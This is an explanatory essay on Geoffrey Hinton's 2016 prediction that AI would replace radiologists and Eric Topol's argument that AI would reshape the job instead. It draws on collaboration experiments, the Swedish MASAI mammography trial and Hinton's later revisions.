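# Eric Topol's reply to the prediction that AI would replace radiologists

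## Hinton's 2016 prediction and the separate claims in it

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon read medical images better than radiologists, and said that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton, now a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. Eric Topol, an American cardiologist who wrote *Deep Medicine* (2019), has argued since 2016 that AI would change the radiologist's job without ending it.

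A radiologist is a physician who specialises in interpreting medical images, such as X-rays, ultrasound, and the cross-sections of the body that CT and MRI scanners produce. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, radiologists also communicate diagnoses, weigh what patients want, check quality, teach, and carry out procedures. The economist Joshua Gans estimates that diagnosis takes about a third of their time and that much of the rest goes to supervising examinations, talking to the doctors who ordered them, and adjusting how the scanners run. A diagnosis can depend on more than one image. In *Premature Autopsy*, the physician Robert Wachter describes a radiologist who has to compare a CT scan of a mass in the pancreas with an ultrasound from four months earlier and an MRI from two years earlier. It can also depend on the patient's history, since the same faint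 smudge on a chest X-ray can be normal in one person and pneumonia in another.

### What Hinton said in Toronto

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton was speaking on stage at a machine learning conference in Toronto. The podcast Data Skeptic gives the event's name as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and that neither pushed back.

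In 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists because it would get a lot more experience. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," as quoted by a radiology trainee in The New Republic in 2024. Later accounts often leave out the ten-year figure, and Wachter's version of the quotation replaces it with an ellipsis. The omission makes the prediction look worse than it was, because five years ran out in 2021 and ten only in 2026.

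At the same Toronto conference, Hinton made the comparison that people remember best, saying that anyone working as a radiologist was "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" and had not yet looked down. (In the Road Runner cartoons, the coyote keeps running through the air until he notices that the ground is gone.) *AI: A tool or a replacement for radiologists?* (Fischer and Chamoff, 2017) quoted the line from a video of Hinton that an audience of radiologists watched in New York in September 2017. He may also have repeated it to The New Yorker. In 2026, Hinton said that the prediction had been "just a lecture at a hospital" and that he did not consider it a public statement. He may well have said something similar at a hospital, but the video and Gans's account both place the famous words at the conference.

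Gans found the argument compelling at the time. Deep learning had just had great success with images, and a radiologist's diagnosis looked like another case of image recognition. Hinton also answered the complaint that a neural network cannot explain its conclusions. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he drew a "2" and pointed out that he could produce other 2s with none of the features people name when asked what makes it a 2. On this view, radiologists cannot fully explain their judgements either, and patients care most about getting a correct diagnosis in time.

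### Four claims in one statement

Gans separates the forecast, that AI will take over diagnosis, from the prescription, that training should stop, and observes that only the forecast lay within Hinton's expertise. A finer division is more useful, because the statement contains four claims:

- AI will read medical images better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest.
- Once AI reads better, nobody needs radiologists.
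- Training should therefore stop now.
- There are already enough radiologists.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The forecast about reading scans gained some support in September 2026, when researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and several partner institutions published in *Science* a model that reads abdominal CT scans, DAMO RADAR. According to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), the team tested it on 146 conditions in 18 organs, and its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of 26 radiologists. On nearly 40,000 real examinations it scored 0.913 on a standard measure of how well a test separates people with a condition from people without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is close to what Hinton forecast, and it came in the tenth year. The model covers only one kind of scan of one part of the body, so the result supports the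 forecast for abdominal CT but doesn't show whether it holds for the rest of radiology.

Suppose the forecast came true everywhere. It still would not follow that radiologists had nothing to add. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives an imaginary example in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*: AI finds 95 percent of the nodules on chest CTs and radiologists find 90 percent. The AI is better, and yet a radiologist will catch some of the 5 percent that it missed, because the two make different mistakes. How much this is worth depends on how different the mistakes are. If they were entirely unrelated, the radiologist would find nine in ten of the missed nodules, and the pair together would find 99.5 percent. If people and machines stumbled over the same hard cases, the gain would be close to nothing. (The sum also assumes that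 the radiologist never talks the AI out of a correct finding.)

A hospital could also do without radiologists before AI read scans better than they do, if the software were about as good and much cheaper.

The claim that there were "plenty of radiologists already" is about 2016 and has little to do with AI. It depends on how many scans doctors order and how many radiologists retire. If there had been a surplus, cutting training places would have made sense even without AI. During a shortage, the same cut would have been dangerous even if AI was certain to arrive in ten years, because patients need their scans read in the meantime.

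The remaining claim, the advice to stop training radiologists, is the only one of the four that anybody could act on and the one most sensitive to dates. The New Republic's trainee describes the American route after college: four years of medical school, a year of general medicine, four years of radiology, and one or two more in a subspecialty. A doctor who left medical school in 2016 and took that route would have finished in 2022 or 2023. A student who entered medical school that autumn would finish in 2026 or 2027. So if hospitals had turned away the graduates of 2016, the number of working radiologists would not have changed as a result for about six years, and the first effect would have come after Hinton's five-year date. If hospitals had seen in 2021 that the forecast was failing and started training again, the first new specialists would have arrived in 2027 or 2028, and five years'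 worth of specialists would be missing.

Hinton's argument has some merit. Someone who starts ten years of training is planning for a career of several decades, which would still be disrupted if AI took over in 2040 rather than 2021. That is a reason for a student to think hard about entering radiology, or for a health system to trim its intake and watch how AI develops. It does not justify stopping all training at once, which is safe only if the predicted date is right.

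Some students seem to have heeded the warning. The New Republic's trainee knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Wachter reports that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of the country's radiology training places in 2020, which he attributes to fear for the future of the profession, and that the number choosing the field nearly doubled by 2024. But graduates of foreign schools may have filled many of the remaining places, so the 41 percent figure is better evidence of what American students thought than of how many radiologists the country lost.

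### Tasks, jobs and ways of using AI

The step from "AI reads better" to "nobody needs radiologists" confuses a task with a job. A task is one piece of work, such as measuring the volume of a kidney on a scan, while a job is all the tasks one person is employed to do. The radiologist who measures the kidney also reads the rest of the scan, compares it with older ones, phones the surgeon and teaches the trainees. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, software now does the kidney measurement automatically, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* recounts, but the clinic still employs radiologists.

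The distinction between tasks and jobs explains why a job can survive the loss of a task, but not how many people will hold the job. Gans puts diagnosis at a third of radiologists' work. If AI took it over completely and the number of scans stayed the same, a department of 30 radiologists would have work for 20. Keeping all 30 busy would take 50% more scans, assuming that the other duties grow in step with the scans. Whether the number of radiologists stays the same therefore depends on demand, which can't be determined from Hinton's 2016 statement or from the distinction alone.

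It also depends on how hospitals use the software. Augmentation means using AI to help professionals work better or faster while they stay in their jobs, as with the kidney measurement. Radiologists were already using the word in 2016. That November, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that AI would augment the profession and not make it obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016).

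One common form of augmentation is assistive AI, which gives its finding to a radiologist, who reads the same scan and decides. Researchers also tested DAMO RADAR this way. Sina reports that radiologists who saw the model's prompts became 10 percent more sensitive, meaning they missed less disease, and needed over 30 percent less time. If reading is a third of the job, a 30 percent saving frees about a tenth of the working week, which would help a busy department but is far too little to make anyone redundant.

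In autonomous reading, AI issues a result on a scan that no radiologist has read. For example, a system might report a chest X-ray as normal and send the report straight to the patient's doctor. The same program can be assistive in one hospital and autonomous in another, so no one can tell from a high test score which use is coming. Hinton's comparison of radiologists to a coyote with no ground under him makes sense only if autonomous reading becomes the normal way to read a scan.

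### How Hinton has revised the prediction

Hinton first postponed his deadline in 2023, when, according to The New Republic, he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which would mean 2033 to 2038.

He went further in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong on timing but not on direction. In the terms above, he was now forecasting assistive AI. He expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images, and radiologists to become more efficient and accurate.

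Hinton's explanation that he meant only image analysis fits just part of what he said in Toronto. "Deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" can easily be read as a remark about images. But his comparison to a coyote about to fall was about the whole occupation, and his advice on training does not follow from a claim about image analysis alone, because radiologists are trained to do more than analyse images.

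A year later he explained the mistake more fully and candidly in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a clip dated 8 June from Kantrowitz's longer podcast episode *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. The passage on radiologists starts at 26:50 in the full episode, according to the chapter list that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces. Hinton called his forecast a bad one and gave two main reasons. The first was that health care is "elastic", meaning that doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper, so greater efficiency need not mean fewer radiologists. The second was that he had not known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who did not much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

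Hinton said that he was "way early" and that the change is coming much more slowly. He expects the number of scans to keep growing and AI to read almost all of them. Radiologists would perhaps be consulted in a few very tricky cases, and would carry on with their other work, such as discussing treatment with patients. This is a stronger forecast than the one he gave the New York Times, because if radiologists see only the tricky cases, AI reads most scans alone rather than in the partnership he described in 2025. He did not say when this would happen.

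Hinton still claims that AI will read images better than radiologists, but he no longer gives a deadline. He has dropped the claim that radiologists will then have nothing to do. His advice to stop training radiologists relied on both the deadline and that second claim, so it has lost its support even if he never formally takes it back. His new view does not settle whether the world already had enough radiologists, because more scans mean more work but autonomous reading leaves less of it for people. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said he did not know for sure.

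## Topol's argument that AI would change the radiologist's job, not end it

In 2016 Topol and Hinton both expected software to read many scans as well as doctors do. Hinton wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists, while Topol wanted hospitals to train them for different work. Topol and Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed this in an opinion article in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, on 29 November 2016.

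### Displaced but not replaced

Two months earlier, Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel had predicted in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016). Jha and Topol used the same verb to give advice. In the extract printed in *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'*, they wrote that radiologists who want to avoid replacement "must allow themselves to be displaced by computers", which here means giving up some tasks rather than losing the job.

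Their reasoning started from the number of images. A CT scan of several body parts after a serious accident gives the radiologist about 4,000 of them, against one or two for a chest X-ray. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Q&A* (2016), Jha explained that reading a chest X-ray used to be an art, because the doctor had to infer a lot from a little. CT shows disease more plainly, but in a flood of images, and working through them takes little thought. Jha and Topol therefore told radiologists to look for mentally simple tasks and hand them to AI. Their example was screening for lung cancer on CT. (A task can be simple in this sense and still have high stakes, since a missed nodule may be a cancer.)

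Jha and Topol also proposed merging radiology with pathology, the specialty that diagnoses disease from tissue and other samples. Both kinds of doctor extract medical information from images, and if software took over that step, their remaining work would be much alike. They called the new doctor an "information specialist", who would judge which of the AI's findings matter, advise whether another test is worth doing, and combine scans, tissue samples and laboratory results for the doctor treating the patient. In an example Jha gave Diagnostic Imaging, a young athlete faints, and a recording of the heart's electrical activity shows a pattern that also occurs in a disease of the heart muscle. The specialist compares it with data from a wearable device or from the patient's genes and decides whether the pattern is a warning or a false alarm.

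The proposal went well beyond assistive AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?* (2016), information specialists would not search the scans themselves, and each might manage several AI systems. Jha and Topol thought one specialist could handle screening for an entire African town. This is close to autonomous reading supervised by a doctor, and it needs far fewer doctors per scan. Jha and Topol still expected the profession to thrive, because they believed automation in the wider economy had redefined jobs more than it destroyed them. That may be true of the whole economy, but a single occupation can still shrink. Telephone companies, for example, kept growing after automatic exchanges made most switchboard operators unnecessary.

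Topol sounded less sure in the Diagnostic Imaging interview, three weeks after the article. He expected AI to reach radiology and pathology first, then the rest of medicine. IBM had not meant to replace radiologists when it bought the imaging company Merge, he said, but "in effect, we're headed to that unless we figure out a better plan". So from the start, his claim that the job would survive depended on the profession reorganising itself. He made a similar argument in WIRED in January 2017, shortly after researchers had described a program that identified skin cancers as consistently as 21 dermatologists. In *Artificial intelligence is still coming for rads' jobs*, Pearson summarises Topol as saying that AI would displace radiologists and pathologists so that they could do other things.

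### From helper to information manager

Jha and Topol returned to the subject in the Journal of the American College of Radiology in February 2018. They agreed that AI would help radiologists and make them more productive, but thought this was the smaller part of the change. AI can combine information from many sources, and someone then has to explain a scan in light of the patient's genes, anatomy and history. They wrote that a report on the image alone would be "like using a map that describes latitude or longitude, but not both".

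AuntMinnie's *How can radiologists prepare for future of AI* lists what Jha and Topol wanted radiologists to do. Radiologists should not interpret advanced scans without the patient's history and laboratory results. They might work inside the intensive care unit or the emergency department, and should advise doctors on whether a scan is worth doing before it is done. Later they would join other doctors in seeing patients. To make time for this, they should give up simple work at once, for example by letting technologists interpret X-rays from portable machines until AI could take over. Trainees would read fewer head CTs, portable chest X-rays and scans for blood clots in the lungs, and would not need to be as good at reading them as their predecessors. AI would get responsibility in stages, much as a trainee does. Jha and Topol thought the change had to start immediately to produce results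 in 15 years, by 2033.

Topol's (2019) survey of medical AI, *High-performance medicine*, discussed a study that shows why speed alone doesn't determine who should read a scan. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai trained a neural network to pick out urgent cases among CT scans of the head. The network was 150 times faster than the doctors but less accurate, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm can triage head CT exams for urgent review*. The researchers designed it for triage, in which software moves scans that look urgent to the front of the queue and a radiologist still reads every one. In triage, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a missed emergency waits longer than it should. If the software read scans autonomously, missing an emergency could send a patient with a bleeding brain home. The researchers had tested the network only in a simulated clinic.

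Topol expected AI to bring large gains in accuracy and productivity over time, but he wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether medicine will use them to improve the relationship between patient and doctor or to erode it. In *Deep Medicine*, published the same year, he argued that AI could make medicine more human by giving doctors back time and attention for patients. In a passage he later read aloud on The Nocturnists' *The Promise of AI in Medicine with Eric Topol, MD* (2023), he acknowledged that the field had made many promises but had little clinical proof.

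### The premises and the objections to them

Together, these texts contain an argument with three premises. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Software can automate only some of that reading. Radiologists can use the time this saves to combine information and talk to doctors and patients. If all three are true, the job will change but survive.

The premise that reading is only part of the job fits Gans's estimate that diagnosis takes about a third of radiologists' time. But that third may be why hospitals employ radiologists. If AI did the reading, technologists could supervise more of the examinations, and the doctor who ordered the scan could get the result directly from the software. Jha himself asked in 2016 whether machines and the doctors who see patients would be enough on their own. He answered that non-patient-facing doctors would keep a role "if it's carefully crafted".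 In the same interview, Topol called radiology and pathology "purely diagnostic" specialties, apart from exceptions such as interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures. That description seems to conflict with the premise, but the two can be reconciled if finding something and working out what it means count as separate tasks. For example, software might report a nine-millimetre nodule, and a doctor would still have to decide whether the patient needs a biopsy.

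Some image reading can be automated and some cannot, but the boundary keeps shifting. In 2016 Jha and Topol counted lung-cancer screening among the tasks AI could take over. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) describes full automation of the first review as the next step for medical imaging in general, leaving physicians to supervise by checking the comprehensive reports that AI writes. He cites EchoPrime, a model for ultrasound videos of the heart. Its developers trained it on more than 12 million videos paired with written reports, and it achieved the best results so far across 23 benchmarks of the heart's structure and function. So it may remain true that some reading cannot be automated, while the share left to people shrinks to very little.

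Supervising the software takes skill, so the 2018 advice on training looks risky. *Stop training radiologists*, an essay by an optimist about AI, raises the worry that clinicians will know when to override the software only if they have read the cases that build judgement. Jha and Topol wanted trainees to read fewer of the cases AI was about to take over. Their information specialist would check a finding mainly against the rest of the patient's data. This would catch a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient, but not a small bleed that the software missed in someone whose headache has a plausible harmless cause, because only a person who can read the scan would see it.

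The most serious objection is to the premise about freed time, because employers decide how that time is used. A hospital that gets its scans read faster can ask for more scans per radiologist or employ fewer radiologists, and neither leaves more time for patients. Some of what Topol said in 2016 supports the objection. He told Diagnostic Imaging that professional fees were among the biggest costs of imaging and that a machine would now be doing the work, so patients could hope for lower prices. He also quoted a Harvard group's estimate that AI could read 260 million images a day for $1,000. (That is one system's daily output at the stated speed of 3,000 images a second.) The $1,000 does not cover the doctors who would supervise the system, and Topol immediately added that they would still be necessary. But if the savings come from lower professional fees, hospitals cannot also spend that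 money on longer conversations with patients.

Topol has since addressed this objection. In 2026 he warned that administrators could use AI to make clinicians see more patients in less time, which he called destructive. He thinks doctors should organise and use their bargaining power to get longer appointments, as he first argued in The New Yorker in 2019. Organising might help doctors keep the time AI saves, but Topol gives no reason to expect that they will succeed. His plan also suits radiologists less than most doctors, because it protects time for outpatient visits, and few radiologists hold many of those. Their equivalent would be the joint consultation he and Jha proposed, and someone would have to agree to pay for it. Topol complains that payment rules have not kept up with medical AI.

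In Big Technology's 2026 conversation with Hinton, the interviewer drew a hopeful comparison with call centres, saying that companies used to keep calls as short as possible, but that the average call is now getting longer and staff can do more for each customer. However, the average could rise simply because AI handles the short calls. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 easy scans at two minutes each and 40 hard ones at ten minutes each, for a total of 520 minutes. If AI takes all the easy scans, the average time per scan rises from 5.2 minutes to ten, although the radiologist spends no longer on any of them. AI has then taken 60 percent of the scans but freed only 120 minutes, or 23 percent of the reading time. Automating the easy scans may therefore threaten fewer jobs than their number suggests, but it also frees less time for the other work Topol hopes radiologists will do.

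Even if employers let radiologists keep that time, someone else might combine the information. Jha and Topol warned in 2018 that it would be "a missed opportunity" if this responsibility fell entirely on the doctors who order scans. Software might now do it too. Topol wrote in 2026 that specially adapted language models (AI systems that work with text) can summarise all of a patient's data accurately and concisely.

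He and Jha had also counted on radiologists' "empathy and wisdom". In 2026 he cited a review of fifteen studies comparing how much empathy patients perceived in text conversations with chatbots and with clinicians. The chatbots did better in thirteen of them. Topol says he had not expected machines to help with empathy, and he now imagines AI coaching doctors to communicate better. The studies covered only written exchanges, so they are relevant to who could explain a scan result by message, but they don't show whether patients would rather have a radiologist in the room.

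### Findings that no radiologist can see

Topol also expects the job to change because AI can find information in an image that even an expert cannot see, an ability he has called "machine eyes" and, in the 2026 essay, "superhuman vision". Software can use an ordinary chest X-ray to detect signs of type 2 diabetes and osteoporosis, estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and predict the risk of diseased arteries over the next ten years. Other programs estimate the risk of heart disease from a mammogram or find pancreatic cancer on a CT scan of the chest. Topol wrote a 2024 article in The Lancet about this practice, which is called "opportunistic" interpretation because the doctor ordered the scan for a different reason.

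Such findings create new work of the kind Jha and Topol had in mind. A woman who comes for breast screening and learns that her arteries may be diseased needs somebody to tell her how reliable the result is and what to do next. That person could equally be her family doctor or a cardiologist instead of a radiologist. Radiologists also cannot check the finding by looking at the image, so they have to supervise the software using statistics on how often it is right. Opportunistic reading means testing many people for diseases nobody suspected, which produces false alarms. Jha had asked in 2016 how likely a healthy person would be to receive an unnecessary diagnosis once AI searched every scan. Topol accepts that the methods need more validation and that it is uncertain whether and when they will reach ordinary practice.

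### How far Topol agreed with Hinton

Topol still thought AI could read scans well. In December 2016 he said that software had already shown it could read X-rays or slides as well as doctors or better. He later told Science Friday, a radio programme, much the same about X-rays, CT and MRI, provided developers train the software on tens or hundreds of thousands of expert-labelled images.

He also helped show that much of the early evidence was weak. In 2020 he co-authored a review in the medical journal BMJ of studies that claimed AI was better than doctors at interpreting images. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* appears to describe the same review. Most of the studies had not assigned patients at random, carried a high risk of bias and did not follow reporting standards, which made their conclusions hard to judge. Those findings apply to the research of that time, and by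 2026 Topol could cite a randomised trial of AI in mammography with more than 100,000 women, and forty randomised trials of colonoscopy in which AI helped doctors find over 20 percent more polyps and similar growths.

Topol seldom mentions Hinton when he discusses radiologists. The main exception is a podcast interview: Topol, in *Ground Truths*, spoke with Hinton on 4 December 2023, the first time the two had met. Hinton called his prediction "daring and incorrect" and already gave the explanation he would repeat in 2025, that he had meant only the interpretation of scans. He now thought AI was comparable with radiologists on many kinds of scan. In ten years it would routinely give a second opinion, and in perhaps 15 the doctor's opinion would be the second one. He reckoned that he had been wrong by a factor of three but "completely right in the long term". (Three times five years gives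 2031, whereas 15 years from the interview gives 2038.)

Topol responded to Hinton's admission by telling him that the projection was "already happening". Radiologists who had just been to their annual meeting in Chicago had told Topol that AI could now write the report as well as read the scan. He said that it might not have taken five years, but that events were approaching Hinton's forecast. Topol had not attended the meeting himself, and what AI can do at a conference is weak evidence of what hospitals use. Still, his reply is his most direct comment on the prediction, and it is closer to agreement than to rebuttal. In the 2026 essay he quotes another remark from the interview, about how much good AI will do in medicine, but does not mention the prediction.

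The two also discussed a Google study in which a language model suggested better diagnoses than 20 internists on more than 300 difficult published cases. As Hinton remembered the results, the internists improved by about 15 percent with the model and by 8 percent with a search engine and the medical literature. Jha and Topol had reserved the task of working out what a patient's assorted findings mean for the information specialist, so the study mattered for Topol's argument as well as Hinton's. Topol wondered whether the model had seen some of the cases during training, and Hinton agreed that this was always a worry.

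One of Hinton's remarks bears directly on the case for augmentation. He said that doctors have egos, so it is a mistake to tell them that AI will replace them. He thought it better to say that AI will give very good second opinions while the doctor stays in charge, which is "clearly the way to sell things". He believed that people would eventually listen to the AI and not to the doctors. He also saw a danger in this, because AI trained on too few patients from a minority group could be wrong about them while everyone trusted it. Topol answered "Right" and moved on to the question of training data, so it is unclear how much of this he accepted.

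## Whether a radiologist and AI should read together or divide the work

Advocates of augmentation usually assume that a radiologist with AI reads better than either does alone. That can happen if the two miss different things, as in Langlotz's example of the nodules. But the radiologist has to know when to believe the software, and experiments suggest that many don't.

### What radiologists did with the AI's opinion

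Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, later wrote about the results with Topol. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologist moved a slider to give its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same case under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the team could see how one person's estimate changed.

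The AI was CheXpert, a research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and given only the image. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the image and the patient's history.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to those predictions but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when they gave a disease a very low probability and hurt when they gave it an intermediate one, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, cut the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

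The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The first was giving the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. They modelled a radiologist's final judgement like this:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds before seeing it)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction (*b*) and their own first estimate (*d*). The estimated weights were 0.26 for *b* and 0.87 for *d*. If the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of pneumonia by ten, a weight of 0.26 multiplies them by only about 1.8. A radiologist who first put the chance at 20 percent should raise it to 71 percent but would raise it only to about 31 percent, assuming they gave their first estimate full weight.

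The second mistake was counting the same evidence twice. For example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and allows for it. The AI then gives a 30 percent chance of disease based on the same shadow, and the radiologist treats this as new evidence and raises the estimate. When the AI's predictions lay between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. This mistake explains the harm because double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction, whereas giving the AI too little weight moves it in the right direction but not far enough.

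In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read each case. AI alone did better than a radiologist who could see its prediction when it was confident that disease was absent, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was unsure. If missing a disease is harmful enough, the best plan involves radiologists in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they work without the AI. But a radiologist who perfectly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction would have beaten the AI, scoring 0.88 against 0.85 (where 1 is perfect). The experiment shows that these radiologists used AI badly, but not whether training could fix that. It tested a model from 2019, and the radiologists' decisions affected no patients.

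### Who benefits, and what happens with practice

A hospital might give AI only to the radiologists it helps, if it could identify them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for them among 140 participants in the same experiment, using all 324 cases and 15 kinds of finding. On a 100-point scale of error, the AI's effect ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3. Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and familiarity with AI did not predict who gained. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either. The effect depended on whether the AI was right, because its errors made radiologists less accurate.

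Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data with all 227 radiologists and found a partial answer. Radiologists whose confidence better matched how often they were right gained more from AI than equally accurate colleagues. Less accurate radiologists also gained more than colleagues who were equally good at judging their own accuracy. The benefit was still small, with average accuracy rising from 90.09 to 90.61 percent.

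These radiologists had little time to get used to the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced AI to flag blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported in the first year, but only 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking so carefully, and the data don't show which. Patients' death rates stayed about the same while the number of scans for these clots that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. That is reassuring, but the researchers have not yet estimated how much of the change the AI caused.

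The worry about careless checking has some basis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 percent when it was wrong, and inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 percent. Radiologists trusted the AI too little in one experiment and too much in the other, so telling them to trust it more would not solve the problem.

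Other studies found more benefit from AI assistance. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) found that AI consistently improved people's reading of X-rays, though some of the largest gains were among doctors who were not radiologists. But people assisted by AI can still do worse than the AI alone. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), eleven radiologists scored 0.698 alone and 0.743 with AI on a measure that averages accuracy on positive and negative cases, while the AI alone scored 0.824. The AI's score rose to 0.841 when the radiologists supported it, but that gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the AI's own score.

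### How Topol came to favour role separation

Topol had expected software to pass its findings to a doctor, who would weigh them against everything else known about the patient. The new evidence suggested that doctors could get this weighing wrong. On 2 February 2025 he and Rajpurkar published the essay "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now" in the New York Times. In the extract printed in gutsandgrowth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they write that the medical community had largely expected doctors and AI together to be "the best of both worlds", and that this assumption might be wrong. The companion piece on Substack was titled "When A.I. Alone Outperforms the Human-A.I. Partnership".

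The essay drew on the chest X-ray experiment. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Rajpurkar and Topol concluded that "simply giving physicians A.I. tools and expecting automatic improvements doesn't work". They added that physicians are not fully comfortable with AI and still doubt its usefulness. Doubt is a weak explanation for this result, because most of the participants who answered the closing survey seem to have liked the tool but used it badly. Only 16 percent of them thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13 percent thought it unlikely to help in practice.

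In July 2025 the two went further in a *Radiology* editorial that proposed role separation, in which AI and the radiologist each handle their own steps or cases instead of both judging the same scan. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Topol said it was "still early" for a definitive assessment but that several recent studies had not found the expected synergy. Rajpurkar said that current evidence favoured neither fully integrated assistance nor complete automation.

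The editorial describes three ways to divide the work. They could apply, for example, to a chest X-ray of a 68-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department with a cough.

- **AI first.** Software goes through the man's records and finds that he used to smoke and had pneumonia last winter. The radiologist reads the X-ray with this summary at hand, sees a shadow and decides what it means.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist reads the X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia. AI then writes the report and suggests a follow-up scan to check that the shadow has gone.
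- **Case allocation.** AI looks at the X-ray and sorts it. If the image is clearly normal, AI clears it and no radiologist sees it. If there is a shadow, the X-ray goes to a radiologist, who may read it alone or with AI.

The experiment gives some support to the AI-first version, since clinical history was the only addition that made radiologists more accurate on average. The doctor-first version protects radiologists' judgement, because the AI offers no opinion until they have made the diagnosis, but then nobody catches what they missed. Order may also matter when AI offers a diagnosis. Kahn (2025) described in Fortune a study in which doctors did best when they gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone.

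Case allocation is the boldest of the three because it includes autonomous reading. AI replaces the radiologist in reading the X-rays it clears, but the radiologist keeps the job because the other X-rays still need a reader. Case allocation resembles Topol and Jha's 2016 advice to hand simple work to AI, and it fits the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues that either the AI or the radiologist should usually decide alone. The risk is that the AI will be confident but wrong, since no one would look at the image again. Rajpurkar and Topol therefore wanted hospitals to pilot the models and measure patient outcomes.

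*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a 2026 conference report, describes a more precise version of the idea from Rajpurkar, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. Clinicians would see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for changing how people and AI share the work comes from breast screening. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to double reading or to reading with AI.

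In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. So AI was used both to set the number of readers and to help them read, but never to clear a scan alone.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
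| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 48,444 fewer readings than the 109,692 done in the group without AI, a reduction of 44 percent. They also found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms, since specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) was the same in both groups.

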